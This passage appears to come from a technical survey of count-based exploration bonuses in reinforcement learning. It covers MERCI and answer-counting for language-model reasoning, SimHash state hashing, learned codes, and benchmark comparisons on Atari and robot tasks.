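Researchers have also used coin-flip counts to train language models to reason. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes a solution to a problem and gets a reward if the final answer is correct. The state is the text so far, and an action adds the next token (a word or part of a word). In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce MERCI, a method that gives the model an extra reward for unusual reasoning.

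The method starts from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to each question, eight in the experiments. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

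The argument for a count-based bonus relies on text having deterministic transitions. The current state and action determine the next state, so the model can be uncertain only about rewards. Zhang and colleagues take the variance of the estimated reward at each token to be proportional to 1/N. They sum these variances over the answer and then take the square root, because the variances of independent sources of uncertainty add. For 100 tokens with variance 1 each, this gives a standard deviation of 10, whereas adding the standard deviations would give 100 and favour long answers.

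The argument is loose for maths problems, which give a reward only at the end. Most tokens have no reward of their own to be uncertain about, so the count serves as a general measure of novelty. Long texts also almost never repeat exactly, so the counts depend on how the network generalises, which the tests in small grids didn't cover.

A second copy of the language model, with a small added network, predicts 20 coin flips at each token. Before the main training begins, the small network practises on answers from the original model, so that ordinary phrasing doesn't look new. The bonus for an answer of length l is

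B = √((1/l) Σᵢ (1/N̂ᵢ))

where the sum covers only the tokens that pass three filters. The first keeps the tokens with the highest bonuses in each answer, 30% of them for maths and 20% for database queries. Another drops isolated tokens and keeps runs of adjacent ones. The last removes material unrelated to the solution, such as pointless repetition, stray code and rare characters. Dividing by l means that B reflects average and not total uncertainty, so the formula departs from the theory that motivates it.

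MERCI then compares B across the answers in the group, keeps only above-average values, multiplies them by a coefficient of up to 0.4 and adds them to the advantage. A cap limits this bonus to half the advantage's absolute value, so it cannot make a wrong answer's negative advantage positive. In the group above, a very unusual wrong answer might earn a bonus of 0.6, enough to lift its advantage of −0.58 above zero, but the cap keeps the advantage at −0.29.

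Because the bonus is capped at half the advantage, it disappears when all eight answers are wrong and every advantage is zero. MERCI therefore has no effect on a maths problem that the model fails in every attempt, and can encourage novelty only through problems that the model sometimes solves. In the corridor and in Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, a bonus is most valuable before the agent has found any reward.

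Zhang and colleagues tested MERCI with GRPO and with DAPO, a refinement of it, on a maths model with 7 billion parameters. They used six sets of maths problems and two measures. Mean accuracy is the average share of correct answers, and pass rate is the share of problems for which at least one of many attempts (8 to 256, depending on the set) is correct. The averages over the six sets, in percent, were:

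| | Mean accuracy | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.5 | 65.2 |
| GRPO + MERCI | 42.2 | 67.4 |
| DAPO | 42.2 | 66.9 |
| DAPO + MERCI | 44.9 | 69.0 |

Mean accuracy rose on every set with both algorithms, but with GRPO, pass rates fell slightly on three of the six sets. GRPO's largest gain in pass rate, from 50% to 60% on the 2025 AIME competition, amounts to three more problems out of 30. The paper reports 65.8 for GRPO's pass rate, which doesn't match its six results.

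Training longer with plain GRPO did not produce the same gains. Going from 120 to 260 steps raised mean accuracy by only half a point and lowered the pass rate to 61.6%, because the model concentrated on fewer kinds of solution. The same narrowing appeared when Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write database queries. On Spider, a test set with unfamiliar databases, GRPO raised the accuracy of the model's single best answer from 69.0% to 74.7%, and MERCI raised it to 78.0%. But the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 94.6% for the original model to 82.9% with GRPO and 85.6% with MERCI.

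The filters affected accuracy more than the choice of formula did. Adding standard deviations instead of variances lowered mean accuracy on the maths problems from 42.2% to 41.9%, while removing the filter for irrelevant material lowered it to 38.9%, below plain GRPO.

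## Counting hash codes instead of states

State hashing returns to a table of visit counts, but keeps one count per hash code, a short label that similar states can share. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) tested this on simulated robots and Atari games and found that even crude codes gave a useful exploration bonus.

### The algorithm

The designer chooses a preprocessing function g, which turns a state into a list of D numbers, and a rule that turns the list into a code, φ(s). The count n starts at zero for every code. Training then repeats five steps:

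1. The agent follows its current policy and collects a batch of experience (100,000 steps for Atari, 5,000 for most robot tasks).
2. The program computes φ(s) for every state in the batch.
3. It adds one to n(φ(s)) for each of them.
4. It adds a bonus of β/√n(φ(s)) to each task reward.
5. A learning algorithm updates the policy using these total rewards.

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can do the last step. Tang and colleagues used TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), which makes a small change to the policy after each batch and then discards the batch. They evaluated the agents on the task reward alone.

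The program updates the counts before it computes the bonuses, so no visited state has a count of zero. Visits to the same code within a batch therefore lower each other's bonuses. If a new code comes up 400 times in its first batch, each of those steps earns β/20, for a total of 20β. An agent that updated its counts after every step would earn about 39β for the same visits.

A bigger difference is that MBIE-EB gives an untried action a high value before the agent has taken it, whereas hash-based counting gives no bonus for a new code until the agent has reached it. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, the agent therefore still depends on undirected exploration at the start.

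### SimHash

Most of the experiments use a hash function called SimHash:

φ(s) = sgn(A g(s))

The program draws the entries of the k × D matrix A from a standard normal distribution once, before training. For each state, it takes the dot product of each row of A with g(s) and keeps only the sign. For example, with the row (0.5, −1), g(s) = (3, 1) gives 0.5, which is stored as a plus, while g(s) = (1, 3) gives −2.5, which is stored as a minus. The k signs form the code, so there are at most 2ᵏ codes.

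Whether two states share a code depends on the angle θ between their vectors. Each row of A defines a boundary through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the sign shows which side of it a state is on. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), which credits the method to a 2002 paper by Charikar, gives the standard argument: a boundary with a random orientation separates two vectors with probability θ/π. All orientations have to be equally likely for this to hold, and *Large-Scale Distributed Learning via Private On-Device Locality-Sensitive Hashing* (2023) notes that normally distributed entries ensure it. One sign therefore agrees with probability 1 − θ/π. The rows are independent, so the probability that all k signs agree is

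(1 − θ/π)ᵏ

At 10 degrees, θ/π is 1/18. Two such states share a code with probability (17/18)¹⁶, or about 0.40, if k is 16, but only 0.026 if k is 64:

| Angle between states | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 10° | 0.40 | 0.026 | 0.0000004 |
| 30° | 0.05 | 0.00001 | practically 0 |

For example, two screens of 52 by 52 pixels, with each pixel either black (−1) or white (1), are about 10 degrees apart if they differ in 20 of their 2,704 pixels.

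These probabilities refer to the random draw of A. Once the program has drawn A, two states either always share a code or never do. Suppose an agent has visited one state 100 times and then reaches another, 10 degrees away. With 16 bits, those visits add 40 to the new state's count on average over possible draws, but in any particular run they add either 100 or 0. With a density model, they would typically add an amount between 0 and 100.

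SimHash also ignores the length of the vector, so doubling every number in g(s) leaves the code unchanged. This matters when states have only a few numbers. If SimHash is applied directly to states with three numbers each, 32 planes through the origin divide the space into at most 994 regions, each with its own code, even though 32 bits allow about four billion codes.

The table of counts can be approximate too. To save time, Tang and colleagues reduced each code to six remainders, one for each of six prime numbers near a million, and kept a separate array of counters for each prime. They took the smallest of a code's six counters as its count, which is too high only if other codes have collided with it in all six arrays. By the formula in their supplement, a new code has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being mistaken for one already seen if the table holds 100,000 different codes,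 and about a 6% chance if it holds a million. In Frostbite, exact counting took 2.7 times as much computation and led to similar scores.

### How many bits to use

The number of bits k determines how finely the counts distinguish screens. If k is too small, an important new screen can share a code with a familiar one and get almost no bonus. If k is too large, almost every screen has its own code, which creates the same problem as counting raw screens.

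Tang and colleagues varied k in two Atari games, applying SimHash directly to the pixels. They set β to 0.01 × 256/k to keep the average bonus at about the same level. The average scores after 50 million steps were as follows:

| | No bonus | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 3,326 | 4,029 | 3,932 | 4,683 | 1,117 |
| Venture | 121 | 0 | 218 | 142 | 263 | 306 |

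A 16-bit hash has only 65,536 codes for 50 million steps, and the agent using it scored nothing in Venture. With 512 bits, the Frostbite agent did much worse than one without a bonus. Tang and colleagues attribute this to codes that pick up trivial image details, making every state seem new and equally worth exploring. But 512 bits gave the best score in Venture, so the right granularity depends on the game.

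They also ran a larger study on Frostbite, with 30 runs per setting. To save time, they had the agents read the console's memory instead of the screen. The agent without a bonus scored 397. With 256 bits, the score rose from 2,583 at β = 0.01 to 7,849 at β = 0.2, then fell to 374 at β = 1.6, where the bonus outweighed the task reward. Tang and colleagues call the method robust because most settings beat the baseline by a wide margin. Every setting with β between 0.01 and 0.8 scored at least twice the baseline, but the choice of β within that range still changed the score by thousands of points.

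The same study compared counting states with counting state-action pairs, as MBIE-EB does. The highest score, 7,849, came from state counts, and Tang and colleagues saw no significant gain from including the action. They suggest this is because a policy in a new state is random enough to try most actions anyway. However, in their table, state-action counts did better in 11 of 14 settings with 64 or 128 bits, while state counts did better in 5 of 7 with 256 bits. This may be because including the action makes the counts finer, which helps when the code is coarse and hurts when it is already fine.

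### Codes for Atari screens

The angle between two lists of raw pixels is a poor measure of whether two game situations are alike, so Tang and colleagues tried two other choices for g.

BASS (Basic Abstraction of the ScreenShots) is a set of image features that researchers designed by hand for Atari games, where most objects are large and have a single colour. The adapted version divides the screen into square cells of C by C pixels. For each cell and each of the three colour channels, it computes

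feature = ⌊B × (sum of the intensities in the cell) / (255 C²)⌋

Each feature is a cell's average intensity, rounded down to one of B levels. With C = 20 and B = 20, as in the experiments, a cell has 400 pixels and a level covers about 13 of the 255 steps of intensity. If 100 pixels of an object 200 steps brighter than the background move into the cell, the average rises by 50, or about four levels. If only 10 move in, it rises by 5 and the feature usually stays the same. BASS therefore records roughly where objects are and ignores small movements.

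The other choice is to learn the code with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. The compressed layer has 256 units, each with a value between 0 and 1. Rounding these values gives a 256-bit code, which SimHash then reduces to 64 bits.

The network trains on the unrounded values, so very different screens can end up with the same code after rounding. Suppose a unit is 0.6 for one screen and 0.7 for another. Both round to 1, but the network can still use the difference to reconstruct each screen perfectly. Training on the rounded values would prevent this, but rounding has no useful gradient to train with.

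Tang and colleagues instead add random noise, drawn uniformly from −a to a with a = 0.3, to each unit during training. The network can reliably distinguish two values only if they differ by more than 2a. If a is greater than ¼, this distance is more than ½, so the two values must lie on opposite sides of ½ and round to different bits.

The training loss has two parts, which the program averages over the states in a sample:

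loss(s) = −log p(s) + (λ/K) Σᵢ min{(1 − bᵢ)², bᵢ²}

Here p(s) is the probability the network's output assigns to the true image, bᵢ is the value of the i-th unit, and λ/K sets the weight of the second part, which is zero when a unit is exactly 0 or 1 and largest when it is ½. Without this part, a unit that isn't needed to reconstruct some screen could stay near ½, and its bit would keep flipping during training.

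Bit flips are harmful because the counts are stored under the old codes. When a familiar state's code changes, the new code has a low count, so the agent gets a high bonus again. The network has to keep training because the agent keeps reaching new kinds of screens. To limit the flips, Tang and colleagues update it only every third iteration, and they also expect the reduction to 64 bits to keep the codes steady.

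The collision formula suggests that the reduction gives only limited protection against flipped bits. If half of the 256 bits are ones and a single zero flips, the vector turns by about 5 degrees, and all 64 signs stay the same only about 16% of the time. Most of the stability must therefore come from the 256 bits rarely flipping. Learning a screen well makes flips less likely because it pushes the units close to 0 or 1, where further training barely moves them.

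### Results on robots and Atari

The robot experiments used four tasks with sparse rewards: driving a car out of a valley, swinging a pole upright, making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run forward, and steering a swimming robot to collect objects. The half-cheetah, for example, gets a reward only after its body has moved more than five units forward. With 32-bit SimHash codes and β = 0.01, the agent reached the goal in all four tasks, while TRPO with ordinary random noise never did.

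Tang and colleagues also compared their SimHash agent with VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), which rewards the agent for gaining information about how the environment works and needs a Bayesian neural network to measure that information. SimHash did about as well as VIME on the car, better on the swimmer and worse on the half-cheetah.

For Atari they chose six games that require a lot of exploration. Training lasted 50 million steps, or 200 million frames, with β = 0.01. The program computed codes from the latest frame only, although the policy received the last four. The scores are averages over five runs, or three for the autoencoder, and the last column shows the published scores of the DQN agent with CTS pseudo-counts:

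| Game | TRPO | + SimHash on pixels | + SimHash on BASS | + SimHash on autoencoder | DQN + CTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.5 | 31.6 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 29.2 |
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 4,683 | 3,150 | 5,214 | 1,450 |
| Gravitar | 486 | 468 | 604 | 482 | – |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 238 | 75 | 3,439 |
| Solaris | 2,758 | 2,897 | 1,201 | 4,467 | – |
| Venture | 121 | 263 | 616 | 445 | 369 |

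Even hashing raw pixels nearly doubled the score in Freeway and more than doubled it in Venture. The autoencoder code scored highest of the three in Freeway, Frostbite and Solaris, and BASS scored highest in the other games. In Solaris, however, the agent with BASS scored less than half as much as the agent with no bonus.

The large gap to CTS in Montezuma's Revenge is weak evidence about hashing, because the two agents learn differently. DQN stores old experience and can learn from a rare reward many times, while TRPO uses each batch once. Tang and colleagues point out that A3C+, which also learns only from fresh experience, scored far below DQN even with a CTS bonus.

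### What a good code leaves out

Tang and colleagues also tested agents that played Montezuma's Revenge by reading the game's memory instead of its images. Changing only the policy's input in this way raised the score with BASS codes to 2,500, so much of the earlier shortfall probably came from the difficulty of learning from images.

They then designed a code by hand, called SmartHash. It contains the room number, the player's position, whether the deadly beams are on, and a memory entry that records the state of objects such as doors and the key. They divided the player's coordinates by a grid size and rounded down, so that small movements didn't change the code. After 50 million steps, the average score was 2,598 with a grid size of 1, 3,533 with 10 and 1,921 with 60. The best agent with a grid size of 10 reached 6,600 after 100 million steps.

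Adding information to the hash code could lower the agent's score. When Tang and colleagues included the positions of the enemies in the first two rooms, the average score after the longer training was 1,672, compared with 5,661 without them. The agent earned bonuses for watching enemies move in the distance and neglected the other rooms. Replacing the enemy positions with random numbers raised the score to 3,112, probably because random numbers inflate the bonus everywhere, not only where there are enemies to watch.

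The code can leave out an enemy's position, even though the player has to dodge the enemy, because the policy still sees the enemy and the code only has to identify the situations worth reaching. Tang and colleagues conclude that a code should group states by their relevance to the task, not by how they look. SmartHash required knowledge of the game's memory layout and which parts of it matter, and a designer often won't have that knowledge for a new problem.

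### A hash table is a density model

Hashing and density models look like rival approaches, but Tang and colleagues point out that a table of hash counts is itself a simple density model. After t steps, it gives a state the probability

ρ(s) = n(φ(s)) / t

This is a frequency table over codes, so it is learning-positive and its pseudo-count is exactly n.

This formulation avoids an error that Ali Taïga and colleagues found in pseudo-counts for groups of similar states. In the earlier example of a ten-cell room with 100 visits, each cell had a pseudo-count of about 110. With one hash code for the whole room, each cell has a count of 100. The counts differ because the hash table gives each state the whole frequency of its code rather than a share of it. The probabilities of all the states can then add up to more than 1, so this is a distribution over codes rather than states.

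### Counting final answers in language-model training

The same method works in language-model training when a long text has a natural code. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, represent each solution to a maths problem by its final answer. They keep a count N(x, a) of how often the model has given answer a to question x, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same.

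Their starting point was a loss of variety during training. Models trained with GRPO, which MERCI also builds on, eventually solved fewer training questions than the original model did with the same number of attempts, and gave fewer distinct answers to questions they had not yet solved. GRPO learns nothing from a question when every attempt is wrong, so the loss of variety on unsolved questions must have spread from the solved ones.

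Counting whole solutions would be hopeless, since there are exponentially many. But the original models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even over a large number of attempts, and a table can easily hold that many. The bonus is the familiar one:

b(x, a) = min{1, 1/√N(x, a)}

The program multiplies the bonus by a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the model, and adds the result to GRPO's advantage. Unlike MERCI's capped bonus, this one still has an effect when all eight answers to a question are wrong. Song and colleagues also leave the final answer's tokens out of the policy update, so that the model can't earn bonuses by attaching unusual answers to its usual reasoning.

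This version, which they call UCB, solved more training questions but didn't reliably improve test scores. They suspect it encourages too many repeat visits to wrong answers. An answer's correctness has no noise, so one attempt is enough to rule out a wrong one.

Two other versions subtract a baseline, so the exploration term can also be negative. UCB-Mean subtracts the average bonus of the other answers in the batch, and UCB-Con subtracts a constant. If the constant is 0.5, the term is positive for an answer with fewer than four visits and negative for one with more. On the easier of their two datasets, Song and colleagues set the constant to 1, so the term is never positive and only penalizes repetition. Both versions drop the exploration term when every answer in the batch is correct, since otherwise they would penalize the model for repeating a correct answer.

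All three versions are historical, meaning that they use counts from the whole of training. A fourth, called Batch, looks only at the current set of answers and penalises each one by the number of other answers that match it, divided by the size of the set. Suppose a model answers "12" six times and "15" twice, and the historical counts are now 100 and 2. Before multiplication by the coefficient, the exploration terms are:

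| | "12" | "15" |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| UCB-Mean | −0.17 | 0.52 |
| UCB-Con (constant 0.5) | −0.40 | 0.21 |
| Batch | −0.63 | −0.13 |

Historical and batch exploration have different aims. A model could maximise a historical bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times, which would explore new answers over training but produce no variety within the batch. The batch objective, in turn, could be satisfied by giving the same eight different answers in every batch. Variety within a batch matters for a user who samples many solutions and needs only one to be right.

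Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on an easy dataset (the 7,500 training questions of MATH) and a medium one (3,840 questions from the DAPO collection). They tested the models on competition problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 32 attempts at the end of training, averaged over three runs:

| | Llama, easy | Llama, medium | Qwen, easy | Qwen, medium |
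|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| UCB | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| UCB-Mean | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| UCB-Con | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Batch | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

Batch had the highest 32-attempt score in three of the four settings. UCB-Con had the highest single-attempt score in three of them, and in all four when Song and colleagues compared each method's best checkpoint. Many of the gains are only one or two points, which is about as much as some results varied between runs.

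The bonuses slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it. For Llama on the medium dataset, GRPO's 32-attempt score fell from 47.4% at its best checkpoint to 36.2% at the end, while Batch's fell from 46.9% to 41.0%. Song and colleagues also trained Llama on 996 questions that the original model had failed in all 512 attempts. The bonuses helped more on these questions, in both questions solved and distinct answers found, but training on them didn't meaningfully improve any method's results on the test problems.

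They also prove a result about when shared counts can help, using a bandit whose K arms stand for possible solutions and whose m outcomes stand for final answers. The reward depends only on the outcome. Having far fewer outcomes than arms doesn't, in general, make the problem easier. If only one solution in a million leads to the right answer, any algorithm may need on the order of a million attempts, because it can't tell in advance which solutions share an answer. If seeing an answer once lets the agent recognise every solution that leads to it, regret falls to order √(mT log T) over T attempts. The benefit of sharing counts therefore depends on how well the language model generalises from one solution to others with the same answer.

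The method needs tasks whose answers can be checked and that have only a few likely answers, which rules out most open-ended writing. The code is also very coarse, since two correct solutions share a count even if they use entirely different approaches, and the model gets no extra bonus for finding the second.

### Hashing hidden states and learned labels

A more general approach would be to hash the language model's internal representation of a solution. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried this with SimHash in *CDE*. They condensed each question and response into one vector from the model's last layer, using either a single position near the end or the average over all positions. Most responses landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts hardly distinguished them, and Dai and colleagues abandoned counting.

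They think the crowding occurs because the vectors can't capture the differences between long chains of reasoning. But they don't report the number of bits, and too few bits would have the same effect. The collision formula gives two vectors 5 degrees apart a 64% chance of sharing a 16-bit code and a less than 0.1% chance of sharing a 256-bit code. More bits would separate the responses, but only by differences that the vectors capture, which might be differences in wording.

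*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) likewise describes count-based exploration as unsuited to large decision spaces. It uses an elliptic bonus on the model's hidden states instead:

b = √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ = λI + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ

In this formula, φ is the vector for the new response, the φᵢ are the vectors for earlier ones, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. If every state has its own coordinate, the bonus is 1/√(N + λ), almost the same as the tabular one. Otherwise, a visit to one state also counts partly toward similar states. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent has seen the vector (1, 0) 100 times. A vector of the same length 10 degrees away gets a bonus of 0.20, as if it had about 25 visits. SimHash would give it all 100 visits or none. According to Dai and colleagues, the drawback is that inverting Λ takes a lot of computation when the vectors are long.

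Dai and colleagues instead train several value estimates on different samples of the data and use their disagreement as the bonus. They prove that in linear problems this disagreement converges to a multiple of the elliptic bonus. With 16 estimates, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on four sets of maths problems rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. The theorem doesn't fully explain such gains. Under it, the bonus converges to zero if every estimate trains on all the data, but with 4 estimates, training each on all the data worked as well as training each on half.

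Hash-like codes are also used in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try actions itself. A low count there means the value estimate may be unreliable, so the program subtracts a term proportional to 1/√n instead of adding it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) learn the codes for this penalty in *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary grid becomes unmanageable in high dimensions, since ten intervals along each of 20 dimensions give 10²⁰ cells. Their network instead compresses a state-action pair into 64 numbers, splits these into four groups, and replaces each group with the nearest of 256 learned vectors. The labels of the four chosen vectors form the code.

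Four labels with 256 possible values each allow about 4.3 billion codes. On a simulated running task, training failed with one or two labels, which allow 256 and 65,536 codes, while eight labels did no better than four. The agent also failed to learn with ordinary training, which left about 40% of the learned vectors unused. Chen and colleagues fixed this with an update that moves every vector towards the data, not just the nearest one. Over 15 robot-control datasets, their method averaged 83.3 points, compared with 78.5 for a similar method that counts grid cells and 82.3 for one that uses RND as the penalty.

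## What the bonuses achieve when compared on equal terms

Scores for different bonuses are hard to compare because the experiments differ in much more than the bonus. On Montezuma's Revenge, CTS pseudo-counts averaged 3,439 points with a DQN agent after 100 million frames, while hash codes computed from the screen averaged at most 238 with TRPO after 200 million. Burda and colleagues trained their RND agents with a modified version of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm similar to TRPO). Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level, but the RND agents trained on up to 1.97 billion frames, almost 20 times as many as the CTS agent. The differences between these results could come from the bonus, the learning algorithm or the amount of experience. The experiments also used different sets of games, and only some used sticky actions.

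Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* that such differences make it nearly impossible to assess progress in exploration. They therefore tested several bonuses on the same agent, trained under the same conditions each time.

### One agent with six ways to explore

The extended version of the study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020 and covers 60 games. Every agent in it is Rainbow, a descendant of DQN. This implementation of Rainbow looks three steps ahead in each update instead of one, replays experience more often if it has more to learn from it, and predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. The agents explore in six ways:

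- ε-greedy, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames
- CTS pseudo-counts
- PixelCNN pseudo-counts
- RND
- ICM (Intrinsic Curiosity Module), whose bonus is the error in predicting the next state from the current state and action. It predicts learned features instead of pixels, and it learns those features by guessing which action led from one state to the next, so they should leave out whatever the agent can't influence.
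- Noisy networks, which add random noise to the weights of the value network and use no bonus

The four agents with a bonus also followed the ε-greedy schedule, so they differed from the ε-greedy agent only in the bonus. Each agent trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and the scores are averages over five runs. No agent used the mixed Monte Carlo return.

Taïga and colleagues tuned each bonus for its final score on Montezuma's Revenge, trying from 8 settings (for CTS) to 54 (for ICM). They did not tune Rainbow's own settings, ε-greedy or noisy networks. The best coefficient for CTS was 0.0005, a hundredth of the value in the 2016 experiments, so a coefficient that suits one agent can be far too large or too small for another. They tested RND's bonus without the other techniques in the original paper, which they acknowledge were critical to RND's final performance.

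### Montezuma's Revenge

The average scores on the tuning game were as follows:

| Frames | ε-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | RND | ICM | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 232 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| 50 million | 553 | 2,550 | 2,529 | 2,790 | 1,161 | 2,493 |
| 100 million | 780 | 5,119 | 4,365 | 5,189 | 2,450 | 2,486 |
| 200 million | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |

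CTS, PixelCNN and RND all raised the final score to about six or seven times that of ε-greedy. RND, the newest of the three, did about as well as CTS, the oldest. Nearly all of the progress came in the first 100 million frames.

Scores also depend heavily on the base agent. Rainbow with the CTS bonus scored 5,119 after 100 million frames, compared with 3,439 for the 2016 agent, which also used the mixed Monte Carlo return. Rainbow with noisy networks and no bonus scored 2,435, nearly as much as the 2,514 that Ostrovski and colleagues reported for DQN with PixelCNN.

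The abstract of *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* suggests that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may come more from changes in architecture than from better exploration. That is a reasonable explanation for the progress from one bonus to the next, but it doesn't explain the gap between having a bonus and having none, because the architecture was the same with and without the bonus.

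### The other hard games

Bellemare and colleagues had classified seven games as having both hard exploration and sparse rewards. On the six besides Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses brought no consistent benefit. These are the scores after 200 million frames, with settings tuned on Montezuma's Revenge:

| Game | ε-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | RND | ICM | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
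| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −7 | −11 | −2 | −36 | −16 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |

In Gravitar, ε-greedy clearly outperformed every other method. The bonuses may not have caused this gap, since noisy networks, which use no bonus, scored just as low.

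The result for Private Eye depends on when training stops. After 100 million frames, PixelCNN scored 26,765 points, more than twice the score of ε-greedy. After 200 million, it scored less than half as much as ε-greedy. Five runs per method are too few for a firm ranking on this game.

Researchers had labelled these games hard because DQN with ε-greedy exploration scored poorly on them. Rainbow with ε-greedy alone scores higher in Venture and Gravitar than DQN did with the PixelCNN bonus. Taïga and colleagues suggest that progress in these games may have come from better credit assignment, which means working out more accurately which earlier actions led to a reward.

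### Easy games and the full suite

A good exploration bonus should also do little harm where exploration is easy. Taïga and colleagues tested this on Asterix, Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders. CTS did worse than ε-greedy on all but Seaquest, where it scored 27,028 against ε-greedy's 16,045. In Space Invaders it scored 2,229 against ε-greedy's 4,172. RND and ICM roughly matched ε-greedy overall. Noisy networks did best in Asterix and Space Invaders, scoring more than twice as much as ε-greedy in each.

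Across all 60 games, the final scores in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* compare with those of ε-greedy as follows (the remaining games are ties):

| | CTS | ICM | PixelCNN | RND | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games with a higher score | 18 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 44 |
| Games with a lower score | 41 | 36 | 33 | 34 | 16 |

Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, but some are very large. In Elevator Action, CTS scored zero while ε-greedy scored 75,946. RND cut the score in Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675, and ICM cut the score in Enduro from 2,153 to 32. In Tennis, by contrast, both kinds of pseudo-count scored about 23, close to the maximum of 24, while ε-greedy scored about zero.

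Taïga and colleagues compared areas under the learning curves and also found that the bonuses helped in a few games and hurt by a roughly equal amount in others. The bonuses did not help more in the hard-exploration games, so they were not simply improving performance on hard games at the expense of easy ones.

They also report that performance on Montezuma's Revenge is anticorrelated with performance on the full suite. Because only five methods were compared, this result depends heavily on noisy networks, which came last on Montezuma's Revenge and first elsewhere. By the counts above, RND ranked first on Montezuma's Revenge and second across the suite. A high score on Montezuma's Revenge therefore doesn't reliably predict either good or bad performance on the other games.

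### Tuning and longer training

The bonuses might have done badly elsewhere because Taïga and colleagues had tuned them on Montezuma's Revenge, which calls for unusually strong exploration. To check, they tuned CTS and RND again on five easier games: Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout. Scores on these games improved, with the advantage of CTS over ε-greedy in Seaquest, for example, rising from 120% to 140%. But neither bonus improved on easy games outside the tuning set. Both were still far ahead of ε-greedy on Montezuma's Revenge.

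The second search lowered the CTS coefficient to 0.0001, a fifth of its earlier value. For RND, Taïga and colleagues searched only over the coefficient and arrived at the same value as before, so only the CTS results test a change of tuning. Those results suggest that tuning on a single game was not the main problem. A separate coefficient for each game might still have helped, but it would have broken the benchmark's usual rule that an agent should use the same settings for every game.

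Taïga and colleagues also extended training to a billion frames on both the hard games with sparse rewards and the easy set. Scores kept rising on the easy games but levelled off or fell on most of the hard ones. The abstract states that no method benefited from the extra training on the hard games, but the results section lists RND on Montezuma's Revenge as an exception.

They attribute the plateau to the bonus, which can collapse after long training. By then ε is only 0.01, which leaves little random exploration to take its place. They add that settings tuned for a billion frames would probably do better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that bonuses are useless in long training. The original RND agent, which used a different learning algorithm and additional techniques, made good use of nearly two billion frames.

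### Tasks where count bonuses clearly help

Outside Atari, several experiments with matched controls favour count bonuses. In their robot experiments, Lobel and colleagues ran Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, with and without a bonus. Both the coin-flip bonus and RND beat plain SAC on all nine robot-arm tasks. The coin-flip bonus also beat plain SAC on all five harder tasks, including the two where plain SAC never received a reward.

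Lobel and colleagues deliberately made these tasks hard to explore. They kept rewards sparse, and in many of the tasks they removed the random starting positions, which sometimes put the agent close to its goal. They also chose separate settings for each family of tasks. Their results show that a count bonus can be decisive when a task needs exploration, but unlike the Atari study, theirs did not test whether one setting works across very different tasks.

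In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) compared a bonus of 1/√N with ICM, a reward for random behaviour (maximum entropy), a method that learns distinct skills, and no bonus. They used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. All but one of their environments generate a new layout for every episode. They trained PPO agents for 40 million frames, with five runs per setting.

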